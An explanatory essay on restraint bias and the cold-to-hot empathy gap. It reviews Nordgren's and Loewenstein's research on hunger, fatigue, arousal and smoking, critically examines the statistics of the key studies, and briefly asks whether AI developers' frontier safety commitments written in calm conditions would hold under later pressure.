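# Restraint bias and the design of commitments: do people in calm conditions write rules too weak for later pressure?

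## What restraint bias is and why it matters for promises made in advance

Restraint bias is the tendency to overestimate one's ability to control impulses, which leads people to take fewer precautions against temptation. The term comes from the psychologist Loran Nordgren and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, who studied hunger, fatigue, sexual arousal and the craving for cigarettes. It matters for promises because people usually plan their diets, budgets and study schedules when they feel little pressure to break them.

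In an experiment reported in his dissertation, *Thinking about Feeling* (2007), Nordgren offered people entering or leaving a cafeteria one of seven snacks, from a box of raisins to a chocolate bar. Anyone who brought the snack back uneaten a week later could keep it and also got four euros, about ten times what the snack was worth. People who expected to resist their favourite snack had reason to choose it, since they could then have both the snack and the money. People who doubted they could resist it had reason to choose something less tempting, to improve their chances of getting the money. Those who had just eaten chose more tempting snacks than those on their way in to lunch, and brought fewer of them back.

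Psychologists call this diner's condition a cold state because she feels no hunger, craving, fatigue, fear or similar drive or emotion. Someone who does is in a hot state. The cold-to-hot empathy gap is the failure of people in a cold state to foresee how strongly a hot state will move them. "Empathy" normally describes a relation between two people, but it fits here because the calm person understands her own hungry self about as poorly as she would understand a hungry stranger. A gap also runs the other way, as when hungry shoppers buy more food than they later want. Restraint bias is the overestimate of her own self-control that results from the cold-to-hot gap. If she expects tonight's hunger to be mild, she will expect to resist it.

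Much of this framework goes back to George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Out of Control* (1996) he grouped hunger, pain, sexual desire, moods, emotions and drug craving as "visceral factors". These feel good or (mostly) bad in themselves, and they also change how much a person wants other things. Their effect depends on their intensity. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early, while a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has made no decision at all. At intensities between these, people still make choices, but they choose badly and break their resolutions. Some know this about themselves and put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom.

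### Why calm people misjudge

Loewenstein's explanation is that people can remember that a craving was strong, what brought it on and whether it was worse than the one before, but cannot call up the feeling itself. By contrast, most people can run a tune through their heads, and picturing a scene engages many of the brain systems that seeing it would. For pain, Loewenstein relies on a 1993 study by Morley, who asked people to recall a painful event and then questioned them about the memory. 59% could recall at least some aspect of the sensation, the rest could recall none of it, and nobody felt the pain again. Similarly, when Strongman and Kemp asked people to remember occasions of strong emotion, they overwhelmingly described what had happened and gave little account of how it had felt.

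A calm person planning for a craving knows the facts about it but doesn't feel the urge that made those facts matter. Loewenstein distinguishes knowing that one will be hungry at six o'clock from appreciating how the hunger will affect one's choices. He allows exceptions, since some amputees seem to re-experience an old pain in the missing limb, and events that people can picture vividly, such as a visit to the dentist, produce dread in advance. He expects people to underestimate most severely the states they can't picture clearly, such as low mood.

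Nordgren also took seriously a simpler explanation, that people just forget to consider the hot state. When he and his companions carried too little water on a hike in Italy, he blamed the empathy gap, because they had packed while they were not thirsty. A colleague replied that nobody had thought about water at all. If forgetting is the whole explanation, a reminder should correct the error. But when Nordgren told participants in a cold state to make their judgments as if they were in a hot state, they still underestimated its influence. This is good evidence against mere forgetfulness but weaker evidence for the memory account, and Nordgren described the source of the gap as mostly an open question. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) offers a broader account, in which emotions temporarily change what people attend to, how they interpret it and what they want,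 and people in other states have limited access to those changes.

Even a dozen failed diets may not teach a person what hunger does to her, because the same gap affects how people explain their past. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006) found that people in a cold state put past behaviour, both their own and other people's, down mainly to causes other than the drive that was acting at the time. Nordgren gives the example of a smoker who has gone ten days without a cigarette, meets a friend at a favourite café and has "just one". Once the craving has passed, she may decide that she lacked commitment. If she does, she will resolve to be more committed next time and will go back to the café.

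Loewenstein goes further in Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), which reports an interview with him. He holds that people never learn to predict their hot-state behaviour from a cold state, however often they pass from one to the other. This probably understates what people can do, since a person who cannot re-create a craving can still count her relapses and plan from the count. Nordgren suggests that merely knowing about the error may help. He points to Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members begin by admitting that they are powerless over alcohol and repeat the admission at later meetings.

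### From a calm belief to a lapse

Jarrett (2009) gives an everyday example in *Step away from the cookie jar!*, a digest written for the British Psychological Society. A man shopping after lunch is not hungry and sees nothing wrong with buying two boxes of chocolates to put away for the holidays. That night he is hungry, so he takes the chocolates from the cupboard and eats them.

This story follows the causal chain that Nordgren and his colleagues propose. The man is in a cold state, so he overestimates his self-control. He therefore takes no precaution, such as buying the chocolates on the last day or asking someone else to store them. As a result, he spends every evening within reach of the temptation, and more exposure brings more lapses. His willpower may be ordinary, but he has put himself in a situation that requires more than he has.

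The later links matter most for anyone designing a rule. *The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) tested them on recovering smokers. Those with more inflated beliefs about their impulse control exposed themselves to more temptation and had relapsed more often four months later. But the study did not assign these beliefs, so a third factor, such as a half-hearted wish to quit, could have produced both the confidence and the relapse.

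Restraint bias differs from weak willpower because it is a mistaken belief about how much willpower one has. A person with very little willpower who knows it has no restraint bias, and may seldom lapse because she keeps no chocolate in the house. A person with a good deal of willpower can still overrate it. The first person needs help resisting temptation, while the second needs a more accurate opinion of herself. People can also underestimate their self-control. Nordgren notes that someone who believes she has none may never try to use any.

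General optimism is harder to separate from restraint bias. Optimists expect things to turn out well generally, whereas restraint bias concerns control over impulses and shifts with the person's present condition. In one of the Amsterdam experiments, students who had done a long, tiring memory task rated their power over mental fatigue lower than students who had done a short one, and there is no reason why the task should have changed their general outlook on life. The shift is also specific to the state a person is in, since Nordgren found that hungry people had no better insight into fatigue than people in no hot state. Even so, ordinary optimism may account for part of the confidence, because people in hot states still rated their self-control, on average, no lower than the middle of the scale. Other psychologists, including Polivy and Herman, explain unrealistic goals by the pleasure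 of imagining a better future, which requires no empathy gap.

Some people abandon a plan because they have learned something. Loewenstein's contrast between visceral factors and tastes helps to identify them. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the change tends to last. Visceral factors rise and fall quickly with circumstances, and when they have gone the old preference is still there. A person who wants her old rule back once she is calm has lapsed, while one who has thought it over and still prefers the new course has probably changed her mind. The test is imperfect. A woman who planned to give birth without anaesthesia and asks for it during labour has certainly mispredicted what she would want, but she may look back on the request as the right decision. Restraint bias is an error in the forecast, and showing that someone made it does not settle whether her earlier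 or later judgment was better.

### Ambition and binding force

A person who distrusts her later self can use a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalizes a later option, so that she keeps to her plan. Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, had his crew tie him to the mast. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge was less successful. As Nordgren tells it, Coleridge hired porters to keep him out of opium dens by force, but he could still hire other people, and as the craving grew he hired new porters to scare off the old ones.

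Commitments vary in ambition, which is how much they promise, and in binding force, which is how hard they are to break. A commitment can be high in one and low in the other. A man who announces at a New Year's party that he will never smoke again has made an ambitious commitment with almost no binding force, since breaking it will only embarrass him a little. His neighbour, who gives a friend 200 euros to keep if he ever smokes more than fifteen cigarettes in a day, has promised much less but will find the promise much harder to break.

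Restraint bias seems to lead people in calm conditions to set more ambitious goals but weaker penalties for missing them. In one of Nordgren's experiments, smokers who were not craving a cigarette set themselves more ambitious goals for quitting than smokers who were. In another, men who were not sexually aroused chose a smaller fine for themselves if they broke a pledge of abstinence than men who were. Because these experiments tested different people facing different temptations, they don't show that the same person promises more and secures it less, though the theory would lead us to expect this. If people in calm conditions write rules that are too weak for later pressure, the weakness should show in the penalties and enforcement, while the promises themselves may look impressive.

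Calm also makes it easier to impose hardship on one's later self, as Loewenstein illustrates with an alarm clock. In the evening, a person gives little weight to how miserable she will feel when woken, so she readily puts the clock across the room. But for the same reason she may not see the need to, since she expects to get up when it rings. We therefore learn little about whether a rule is strict just from knowing that it was written in a calm period.

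How strongly a rule binds depends partly on who decides, when the time comes, whether it applies. Discretion is the room a rule leaves for the person or body it binds to judge later whether and how it applies. An exception clause states when the rule may be set aside or relaxed. "No alcohol, except at weddings" contains an exception clause, whose terms the drinker settled while sober. "No alcohol unless the occasion really calls for it" leaves her discretion, which she will exercise at the party with a glass in front of her. Many exception clauses contain some discretion, because somebody has to decide whether the stated conditions hold. Neither feature proves that whoever wrote the rule was overconfident. People also leave room in their rules because they expect to learn things, and a rule with no room would prevent them from changing course even for good reasons.

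Companies that develop advanced AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have written rules of this sort for themselves, called frontier safety policies. These policies state what a developer will do when its models reach specified levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Their characteristic element is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model shows capability X, we will have safeguard Y in place or hold back". A developer can make that promise before any of its models has the capability, when doing so requires little sacrifice. The sacrifice comes later, perhaps when a finished model is waiting and a competitor is about to release one. Do policies written in calm conditions hold under that pressure?

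The experiments cannot answer that directly, because their subjects were individuals resisting snacks, sleep, sex and cigarettes, not companies. In *The power of temptation* (2009), a Kellogg School of Management press release on the research, Nordgren remarked that one might ask how much oversight business and political leaders need, but he had not tested the connection. A broken policy would not be enough to establish restraint bias in the people who wrote it either, because they might have known the rule was weak and preferred it that way.

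## The studies that tested restraint bias directly

*The restraint bias* reports four studies, which tested tired students, hungry people outside a cafeteria, smokers who had just received a false test result about their willpower, and people who had recently given up smoking. Nordgren had already described the first two in his dissertation, along with a study of sexual abstinence that the article omits. The abstinence study bears most directly on how people design commitments, because the men in it set the penalty for breaking their own promise. An earlier chapter of the dissertation adds two studies of the goals that smokers and dieters set themselves.

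### Tired students and hungry diners

In the fatigue study, 72 Amsterdam students memorized strings of nine digits. They saw each string for 11 seconds and held it in mind for seven more before typing it in. Nordgren randomly assigned some students to do this 30 times and the rest to do it five times. He then asked everyone to rate their control over mental fatigue and to say what percentage of next semester's studying they would leave until the final week. Students who had done the short task planned to leave 59%, and the tired students 53%. The p-value was .04, meaning a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time if fatigue made no difference.

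Students who spread their work out protect themselves against fatigue by avoiding twelve-hour study sessions. The tired students planned to spread theirs out slightly more, though they still meant to do over half their studying in one week. Both groups had just read that many students at the university do more than 20 of their 40 hours in the last week, which may have moved their answers closer to half. Nobody recorded how they actually studied during the semester.

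The dissertation also probably misplaces the decimal point in the standard deviations of the students' answers, which Nordgren gives as 1.32 and 1.50 percentage points. Values that small would mean that nearly everyone in a group gave almost the same percentage, and a gap of seven points would then have produced a much stronger test result than the modest one he reports. Standard deviations ten times as large would roughly fit his result.

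In the cafeteria study, Nordgren offered people four euros for returning a snack uneaten, and he also recorded what they did later. He began with 91 people and dropped 12 who did not intend to come back, mostly because they would be out of the area. The other 79 ranked the snacks and picked one. People going in to lunch generally took their second or third favourite, while people coming out took their first or second. All 79 had said they meant to return the snack, and 39 did.

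Of the hungry people, 60% brought the snack back, against 39% of those who had eaten. That is a large difference in money, because with four euros at stake the people who had eaten won about 84 cents less on average, and the snacks cost about 35 cents. But the groups were small, and the percentages match 24 returns from 40 hungry people and 15 from 39 who had eaten. The p-value was .06, just above psychology's conventional threshold of .05, and one more returned snack from the hungry group would have brought it under. Jarrett and Live Science's *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests* both report the difference without this qualification. The evidence that people who had eaten chose more tempting snacks is much stronger (p = .002).

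Nordgren did not decide who would be hungry, and people who eat early may differ from people who eat late in ways that affect whether they keep an appointment a week later. He also asked about self-control only after people had chosen a snack, so someone who had picked her favourite had a reason to say that she could resist it. And some of the 40 people who never came back may have forgotten, or decided that four euros was not worth the walk. Still, half of the people who said they would return the snack did not. This is better evidence that people overestimate their self-control than the comparison between the two groups, because it compares their intentions with their actions.

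### What men would stake on their own abstinence

Nordgren adapted the abstinence study from an experiment by Trope and Fishbach, who had found that people will set themselves penalties to make sure they do something they are reluctant to do. He showed 60 men a ten-minute film, either erotic or of a fashion show, and then gave them a pamphlet about a fictitious research project on male fertility. According to the pamphlet, a man could earn 500 euros by giving a sperm sample after three weeks without sex or masturbation, and tests would detect whether he had abstained. It said that earlier participants had found the three weeks difficult, so each man also had to name a cancellation fee, from 0 to 30 euros, that he would pay if he joined and then failed. Six men were not interested, which left 54.

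The men who had watched the erotic film set themselves an average fee of 7.63 euros, compared with 5.37 euros for the others (p = .003). They also rated their control over sexual desire lower, and across both groups, men who rated their control higher set smaller fees.

A man who suspects that he will fail has a reason to raise the fee, since a larger loss would help him hold out, and a reason to lower it, since he will probably have to pay. The aroused men chose the larger fee, as we would expect if they were trying to bind themselves. If they had only been trying to save money, they should have chosen the smaller one.

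Other explanations also fit. The pamphlet described the fee as a contribution to the costs of cancellation, and a man who expects to cancel may think it fair to contribute more. Arousal may also have made the men careless about money, in which case the larger fee was not a precaution. Nordgren found that the men's beliefs about their self-control statistically accounted for the link between arousal and the fee. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, but he measured those beliefs and did not assign them, so the analysis can't rule that explanation out.

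Both fees were small compared with the 500 euros a man would already miss out on if he failed. An extra 7.63 euros raises that loss by about 1.5%. The aroused men used about a quarter of the allowed range, and the unaroused men less than a fifth, so even the men who doubted themselves more set weak penalties. Students' limited budgets may partly explain this, as may the 500 euros, which were already a strong incentive.

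The pamphlet also told the men that the fee would help them comply, so the study does not show that people think of penalties unprompted. The cafeteria study is better evidence on that point, because Nordgren told no one that a dull snack would be safer, and the hungry people still chose duller ones.

None of the men had to abstain, so the study can't show whether 5.37 euros was too little or 7.63 euros was enough. Nordgren concedes that neither this study nor the fatigue study establishes whose beliefs were accurate. The aroused men may have underestimated their self-control and taken a needless precaution. Similarly, smokers at the height of a craving often expect it to keep growing until they smoke, although most cravings fade by themselves. A hot state reminds people how strong an impulse is, but it may also make them think the impulse will never let up.

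### Bigger goals in calm moments

The evidence on ambition comes from smokers and dieters. Nordgren randomly assigned 69 people who smoked more than five cigarettes a day to two groups. One group smoked a cigarette within fifteen minutes of the experiment. The other went without for at least two hours, then watched ten minutes of the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* with one of their own cigarettes unlit in their mouths. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that in three years they would no longer smoke. The smokers who had just had a cigarette averaged 5.27, and the craving smokers averaged 4.46 (p = .04).

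Nordgren calls the first group's quitting goals more ambitious, but agreeing that one won't be smoking in three years is as much a forecast as a goal, and it doesn't commit a person to doing anything this week. He also points out that these smokers were not necessarily trying to quit, so their views on quitting may not have been firm.

His study of dieters is stronger on both counts. It covered 307 members of a commercial weight-loss programme, nearly all of them women, who filled in a questionnaire after their weekly weighing. They were actively trying to lose weight, and they had to write down how much they planned to lose in the coming week. On average, dieters who were not hungry planned to lose 900 grams, mildly hungry dieters 780 grams, and moderately hungry dieters 570 grams. The average loss in the previous week had been 516 grams, which an instructor confirmed was typical. Only the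 hungriest group set a goal close to that. The dieters who were not hungry set the highest goals, but they were also the most confident of reaching them and the least satisfied with the previous week.

Nordgren did not manipulate hunger in this study, and he compared the dieters' goals with their weight loss the previous week instead of following them through the next one. The three groups did not differ in weight, time on the diet or the previous week's loss, so these factors are unlikely to explain the different goals. The dieters who weren't hungry were confident that they would reach their goals, which makes it less likely that they named high figures only to motivate themselves.

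In all five of these studies, people rated their control over the impulse from 1 to 7, and the calm group rated it higher. The table gives the averages Nordgren reports.

| Temptation | People | Calm group | Group in a hot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental fatigue | 72 | 5.60 | 5.09 |
| Hunger, at the cafeteria | 79 | 4.91 | 4.32 |
| Sexual arousal | 54 | 5.44 | 4.82 |
| Cigarette craving | 69 | 3.86 | 3.04 |
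| Hunger, among dieters | 307 | 5.06 | 4.49 (mild), 3.74 (moderate) |

The differences are moderate but consistent, and they are the best-supported result in the dissertation. Still, calm people don't always rate their self-control highly. The smokers rated theirs below the midpoint of the scale even when they had just smoked, perhaps because many had tried to quit before and remembered those attempts.

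### Giving smokers false confidence

Hungry people differ from people who have just eaten in more than their opinion of their own willpower, so in the article's third study, Nordgren and his colleagues changed that opinion without changing the bodily state. They gave 53 student smokers a fake test of impulse control and told each one, at random, that they had scored high or low. According to National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb*, those told they had scored high were more likely to believe that they had a lot of control.

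The smokers then played a game in which they would win money if they watched all 95 minutes of *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking. Each of them chose how difficult to make it. According to Scientific American's *Why We Return to Bad Habits*, a smoker could leave the cigarette in another room for the smallest prize, put it on a nearby desk, hold it unlit in the hand, or keep it unlit in the mouth for the largest prize. Smokers with high scores typically held it in the hand, while those with low scores typically left it on the desk. Live Science reports that about 33% of the high scorers lit up during the film, compared with just over 11% of the low scorers.

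Because the scores were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same willpower to start with, so the difference in where they put the cigarette must have come from what they believed about themselves. No other study in the set supports this inference as well, because in the others people's beliefs might have come from their temperament, history or hunger.

The evidence that keeping the cigarette closer led people to smoke it is weaker. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to nine people smoking in one group and three in the other, and a simple chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about .06. The design also could not separate the effect of having a cigarette in hand from the effect of feeling confident. A smoker who believes she has excellent control might relax and light up wherever the cigarette is. To separate the two effects,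 an experimenter would have to give out the false scores and then randomly assign where each person keeps the cigarette.

It is also unclear whether the confident smokers made a mistake. They chose a harder challenge for a larger prize, and about two thirds of them won it, compared with nearly nine in ten of the others. If holding the cigarette paid a third more than leaving it on the desk, the two groups would have won about the same amount on average. A student who smokes every day and has no plans to stop loses little beyond the prize by smoking one more cigarette. That cigarette could do much more harm to someone trying to quit, like the people in the article's last study.

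The experimenters also created the inflated belief. The smokers' behaviour therefore shows how overconfidence affects people who have it, but not how common it is without prompting.

### Confidence and quitting

For the fourth study, the researchers recruited 55 people through a smoking-cessation programme. All had gone at least three weeks without smoking. Scientific American quotes Nordgren as saying that restraint bias helps explain why people relapse after their withdrawal symptoms have ended. Former smokers feel much calmer by then, so the cold-to-hot gap should be at its widest.

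As National Geographic describes the study, the participants who were most confident in their impulse control were less likely to ask others not to smoke around them. They were more likely to spend time with smokers, to keep cigarettes within reach, and to think that they could have an occasional cigarette without truly relapsing. Four months later, more of them had relapsed.

The belief about an occasional cigarette differs from the other measures because it concerns the former smoker's rule, whereas spending an evening with smokers exposes her to temptation. If she allows herself the odd cigarette, she can decide which occasions count, so she is more likely to smoke again even if her cravings are no stronger than anyone else's. Looser rules, as well as more temptation, may therefore have contributed to the confident group's relapses.

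Most research on quitting, by contrast, finds that confident people do better. Psychologists call a person's confidence that she can do a particular thing self-efficacy. Al Thani, Leventakou and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with baseline smoking self-efficacy among male Qatari residents*, call smokers' confidence that they can abstain in high-risk situations a key predictor of whether they succeed. Clinics ask about it for this reason. Gallus, Cresci and colleagues (2023), in *Self-efficacy in predicting smoking cessation*, had 478 smokers at a hospital in Florence rate it from 1 to 10 on their first visit. Researchers in the Japanese city of Suita asked for a percentage instead (*Factors associated with smoking cessation and relapse*), because a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) had found a stronger effect with single questions than with longer questionnaires.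 Nordgren acknowledges that an overwhelming amount of research has found a sense of control to be beneficial, but argues that it helps most when it is realistic.

Confidence predicted success in those studies but relapse in this one, probably because much of a person's confidence is accurate. Someone who smokes six cigarettes a day and once stopped for a year has good reason to be confident, and she is more likely to quit than someone who smokes forty and has never lasted a weekend. In a large group of smokers, differences like these will make confidence predict success even if everybody is somewhat overconfident. To isolate the mistaken part, a researcher would have to measure each person's real capacity separately. The recovering smokers' confidence looks inflated mainly because more of the confident ones relapsed, so we can't also use the study to estimate how much of that confidence was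 mistaken.

Another difference is what people are confident about. One man may be sure he will quit because he trusts the steps he has taken, such as throwing out his ashtrays and avoiding the bar where he always smoked. Another may be sure because he thinks cravings don't bother him, so he sees no need for such steps. Both men would get the same high score on the Suita question, which asks how confident people are of quitting. The 2009 study would separate them because it asked about control over impulses. This does not explain everything, since Al Thani and colleagues use a definition, confidence in high-risk situations, that is close to impulse control.

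Whether confidence helps or harms may also depend on whether people can choose how much temptation to face. A smoker whose colleagues all smoke will meet cigarettes whatever he believes, and he may try harder to refuse them if he thinks he can. Confidence harms him when it leads him to accept invitations he could have declined. The smokers in the film study could choose how much temptation to face, and the people recovering from smoking largely could too. This explanation would reconcile the findings, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

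Timing may matter too. Confidence may get smokers on a first clinic visit to try quitting, but it may make people careless once they have gone three weeks without a cigarette. If so, confidence should start to predict failure some weeks after quitting. This is the weakest of these explanations because its only support here is a sample of 55.

### Sample sizes and replication

No direct replication of any of the four studies appears to have been published. This matters because the samples were small (53 to 79 people) and several of the results on behaviour and plans only just reach statistical significance or fall short of it. In large replication projects in psychology, effects have usually been about half the size of the originals. With 25 to 40 people per group, an effect half as large would often go undetected.

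Live Science notes that most participants were college students and that nobody had tested the wider population. The dieters, aged 21 to 79, and the people in the cessation programme are partial exceptions. All the temptations were everyday ones, and most of the sums of money were small.

Some parts of the claim are better supported than others. People rated their self-control higher when calm in five separate samples, which covered three kinds of impulse, or four if fatigue counts as one. The difference in fees is statistically clear but comes from a single study of 54 men who never had to keep their promise. The evidence that calm people's confidence leads them to lapse more often comes from the snack returns, the film and the recovering smokers. Each of these results has a different weakness, but all three point in the same direction, so they probably reflect a real effect.

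### Staying away from temptation

Nordgren lists three ways people protect themselves from temptation. They can avoid it, as dieters do when they keep cake out of the house. They can weaken the impulse by eating before a party or wearing a nicotine patch. Or they can attach rewards and punishments, such as owing a friend money if they give in.

Many psychologists now regard avoidance as more effective than resistance because it comes earlier. *Unraveling the Relationship Between Trait Self-Control and Subjective Well-Being* sets out a model in which a desire starts with a situation and grows until the person is ready to act on it. Its four strategies follow that order: choosing the situation, directing one's attention, thinking about the temptation differently, and holding back at the last moment. A man trying to quit smoking uses the first strategy when he stays away from the pub where his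 friends smoke. If he goes, he may have to rely on the last.

People with more self-control seem to have less to resist. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) combined four datasets in which 559 people reported their desires in everyday life on 32,049 occasions. Each report included how far the desire conflicted with a personal goal and whether the person had acted on it. People who scored higher on a 13-item self-control questionnaire reported weaker conflicts. They also tended to indulge desires that conflicted little with their goals and to hold back when the conflict was stronger. Both tendencies were associated with better mood, but the researchers measured everything over the same period and warn against reading the links as causal.

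This result seems at first to conflict with restraint bias. The questionnaire asks people to describe their own self-control, so high scorers believe they have plenty of it. If such beliefs usually led people into temptation, high scorers should report more conflict. Much of the discrepancy probably arises because the questionnaire measures broad habits that people have observed in themselves for years, while Nordgren's questions concern a single impulse that they aren't feeling at the time. High scorers may also fail to notice some conflicts. Someone who is sure that one cigarette won't hurt him may report no conflict between smoking it and his plan to quit.

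Researchers are also unsure how high scorers come to have fewer conflicts. They may keep away from tempting places, but Wenzel and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed, with some studies too small to detect the effect, and leave open whether people avoid these places on purpose or as a result of planning their days well. So avoidance probably helps people who use it, but researchers have not established that it is what distinguishes people with high self-control from everyone else.

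People may also avoid taking precautions because of how it makes them look. Gennara and colleagues found in 2023 that observers think a person who uses a strategy against temptation has less self-control than one who relies on willpower alone. A smoker who asks her friends not to smoke near her, for example, may seem weak to them even if the request is sensible. FORRT's *When more is less*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one replication of the finding, by Goto in Japan in 2025, which succeeded.

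In four experiments on fatigue, hunger and sexual arousal, Nordgren found that people in a cold state judged impulsive behaviour, including their own, more harshly than people in the matching hot state did. In one experiment, participants watched a video of a man binge eating, and those who were not hungry thought worse of him because they believed that hunger is easy to control. In the Kellogg School of Management press release, Nordgren advised people to think twice before judging anyone who gives in to temptation.

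## How well people predict what they will do under pressure

Most of the Amsterdam studies could not show whether calm people or people in a hot state were right about their self-control. To find out, a researcher has to record what people expect or plan to do and compare it with what they later do.

A mismatch between what people predict and what they do can have several causes. Suppose a man says on Monday that he will go running on Friday, and on Friday he stays at home. He may have failed to foresee how tired he would be. He may have foreseen it and announced the run anyway, hoping that this would push him to go, in which case he predicted quite well that he would want something different on Friday. Or he may have twisted his ankle on Thursday. Restraint bias concerns the first case, and most of the studies below can't fully separate it from the other two.

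### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person picked either fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps, to receive a week later. Some people picked just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and the researchers told them at which of those times the snack would arrive. A week later the researchers came back with all the snacks and asked everyone to choose again. The participants apparently hadn't expected this, since many felt they ought to take the snack they had first picked.

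About half of the 200 people chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but 83% did on the day. Of the 99 who had picked fruit, 70 changed to an unhealthy snack, while only five of the other 101 changed to fruit. The table shows the results for each group of 50 people. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of who changed their minds.

| State when planning | State when eating | Planned an unhealthy snack | Took an unhealthy snack |
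|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 54% | 88% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | 70% |

The top two rows show a cold-to-hot empathy gap. Both groups were hungry when the snack came, and about nine in ten people in each took something unhealthy. But people who planned just after eating were much less likely to predict this. They made some allowance for their later hunger, since they picked more unhealthy snacks than people planning for the hour after lunch, but not enough.

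The largest change is in the bottom row, where people were not hungry on either occasion. An empathy gap for hunger can't explain it, because their state had not changed. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate benefits and drawbacks. In their example, a person counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. A healthy snack gives her 25 units of satisfaction when she eats it and 200 later, while an unhealthy one gives her 100 at both times. When both are in front of her, the unhealthy snack is worth 150 and the healthy one 125. A week earlier, when all the benefits lie in the future, the healthy one is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. She will therefore choose the healthy snack in advance and switch to the unhealthy one on the day, even if she knew she would.

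For this reason, Read and van Leeuwen argue that the switch was not a failure of prediction. They compare their participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is because they are feeling it, and they demand an effort from their later selves that they won't make now.

This is only partly convincing. Someone who is hungry on both occasions knows what hunger is like, but she may still misjudge how a chocolate bar will affect her when it is offered. The researchers also asked people to pick the snack they would want, not to predict what they would do if they could choose again. People could take that as a request for a forecast or as a chance to settle on something sensible. The study therefore measures the gap between people's plans and their conduct, which was 33 percentage points overall, and only the part of that gap that varies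 with hunger clearly comes from a misjudged state.

Hungry people's plans in the study were closer to what they later took, and Nordgren cites this as showing that hungry people predict their food choices more accurately. But the accuracy seems to be luck. Everyone took more unhealthy snacks than planned, and hunger happened to make people plan for more of them. Even people who planned while hungry for a time when they would not be hungry, and so had a misleading guide, were off by 38 points, compared with 44 for people who planned after lunch for after lunch. Hunger made forecasts worse in a much older study of grocery shoppers by Nisbett and Kanouse, which Nordgren also describes. Shoppers who had gone without food for some time were more likely than the others to buy more than they had expected.

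The effect of immediate temptation also varied between people. In *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Collins reports that 48% of men and 51% of women chose fruit in advance, but only 25% of men and 11% of women did so on the day. Men and women behaved quite differently despite having nearly the same plans, so it is hard to predict from a plan how well a person will keep it.

### Childbirth without anaesthesia

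The psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski studied pregnant women's wishes about anaesthesia in 1984. According to Nordgren, most of the women who intended to give birth without it changed their minds during labour. When Christensen-Szalanski asked them again a month after the birth, their preferences had moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia.

That return suggests that pain changed the women's preferences for a few hours and that they learned nothing lasting from it. But a woman who has been out of pain for a month is in a cold state again and may underestimate how bad the pain was, so her later opinion can't settle whether she was right to ask for relief.

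The study was small, but larger ones find similar reversals. *Initial Preference for Labor Without Neuraxial Analgesia and Actual Use* (Kpéa, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) used a representative survey of births in France in 2010. Among 7,123 women who gave birth vaginally and had a low risk of needing a caesarean, 1,835 said they had initially preferred to do without neuraxial analgesia (pain relief injected near the spine, most familiar as the epidural). Of these, 961, or 52%, had it anyway.

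Much of that 52% may have little to do with bad forecasting. Women given the hormone oxytocin to speed up labour were 2.4 times as likely to have an epidural as women who were not. Oxytocin can make contractions more painful, so some of these women may have judged correctly how they would cope with an ordinary labour and then had a harder one. The cause may also run the other way, because an epidural can slow labour and lead staff to give oxytocin. Women were also 1.4 times as likely to have an epidural where an anaesthetist was always on the unit, which suggests that some women kept to their plan because nobody was available to give them one. And the interviewers asked about the original preference only after the birth, when what happened may already have changed a woman's memory of it.

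*Assisting informed decision making for labour analgesia* reports a trial that recorded both the pain relief women intended to use in labour and what they used. Only 6% had definite plans for an epidural, and about a third had one. Comparing these figures exaggerates the error, because a woman without a definite plan has not predicted that she will refuse. A better measure is that 40% of the women who had no intention of using nitrous oxide (laughing gas) received it. The trial compared a decision aid, designed to help women weigh up the options, with an ordinary pamphlet, and the two groups did not differ significantly in what they used or in how far it departed from their intentions. Better-organised information before labour apparently did not make plans more accurate, though the women given a pamphlet also had some information.

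### Young smokers

The snack and childbirth studies recorded choices and preferences, but a smoking survey asked people directly for a prediction. Monitoring the Future, a long-running University of Michigan survey of American high-school students, asked final-year pupils whether they thought they would be smoking five years later, then followed them for five to six years. The Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994), edited by Lynch and Bonnie, reports the results.

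Among occasional smokers, who smoked less than one cigarette a day, only 15% expected to be smoking in five years. At the follow-up, 42% had not quit (Nordgren gives 43%), and 37% of the whole group were smoking more than before. Among those who smoked a pack a day, about 68% expected to still be smoking, and 87% were. Nordgren wrongly writes that only 30% of these heavier smokers thought they would still be smoking, when about that share thought they would not.

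The corrected figures suggest that pack-a-day smokers had a more realistic view of their future. Their forecast was off by 19 percentage points, compared with 27 for occasional smokers. But pack-a-day smokers who expected to quit were wrong more often than occasional smokers who expected to quit. Among pack-a-day smokers, 32% expected to quit and 13% did, so even if everyone who quit had predicted it, about six in ten of those who expected to quit were wrong. Among occasional smokers, 85% expected to quit and 42% were still smoking, so at most half of those who expected to quit were wrong.

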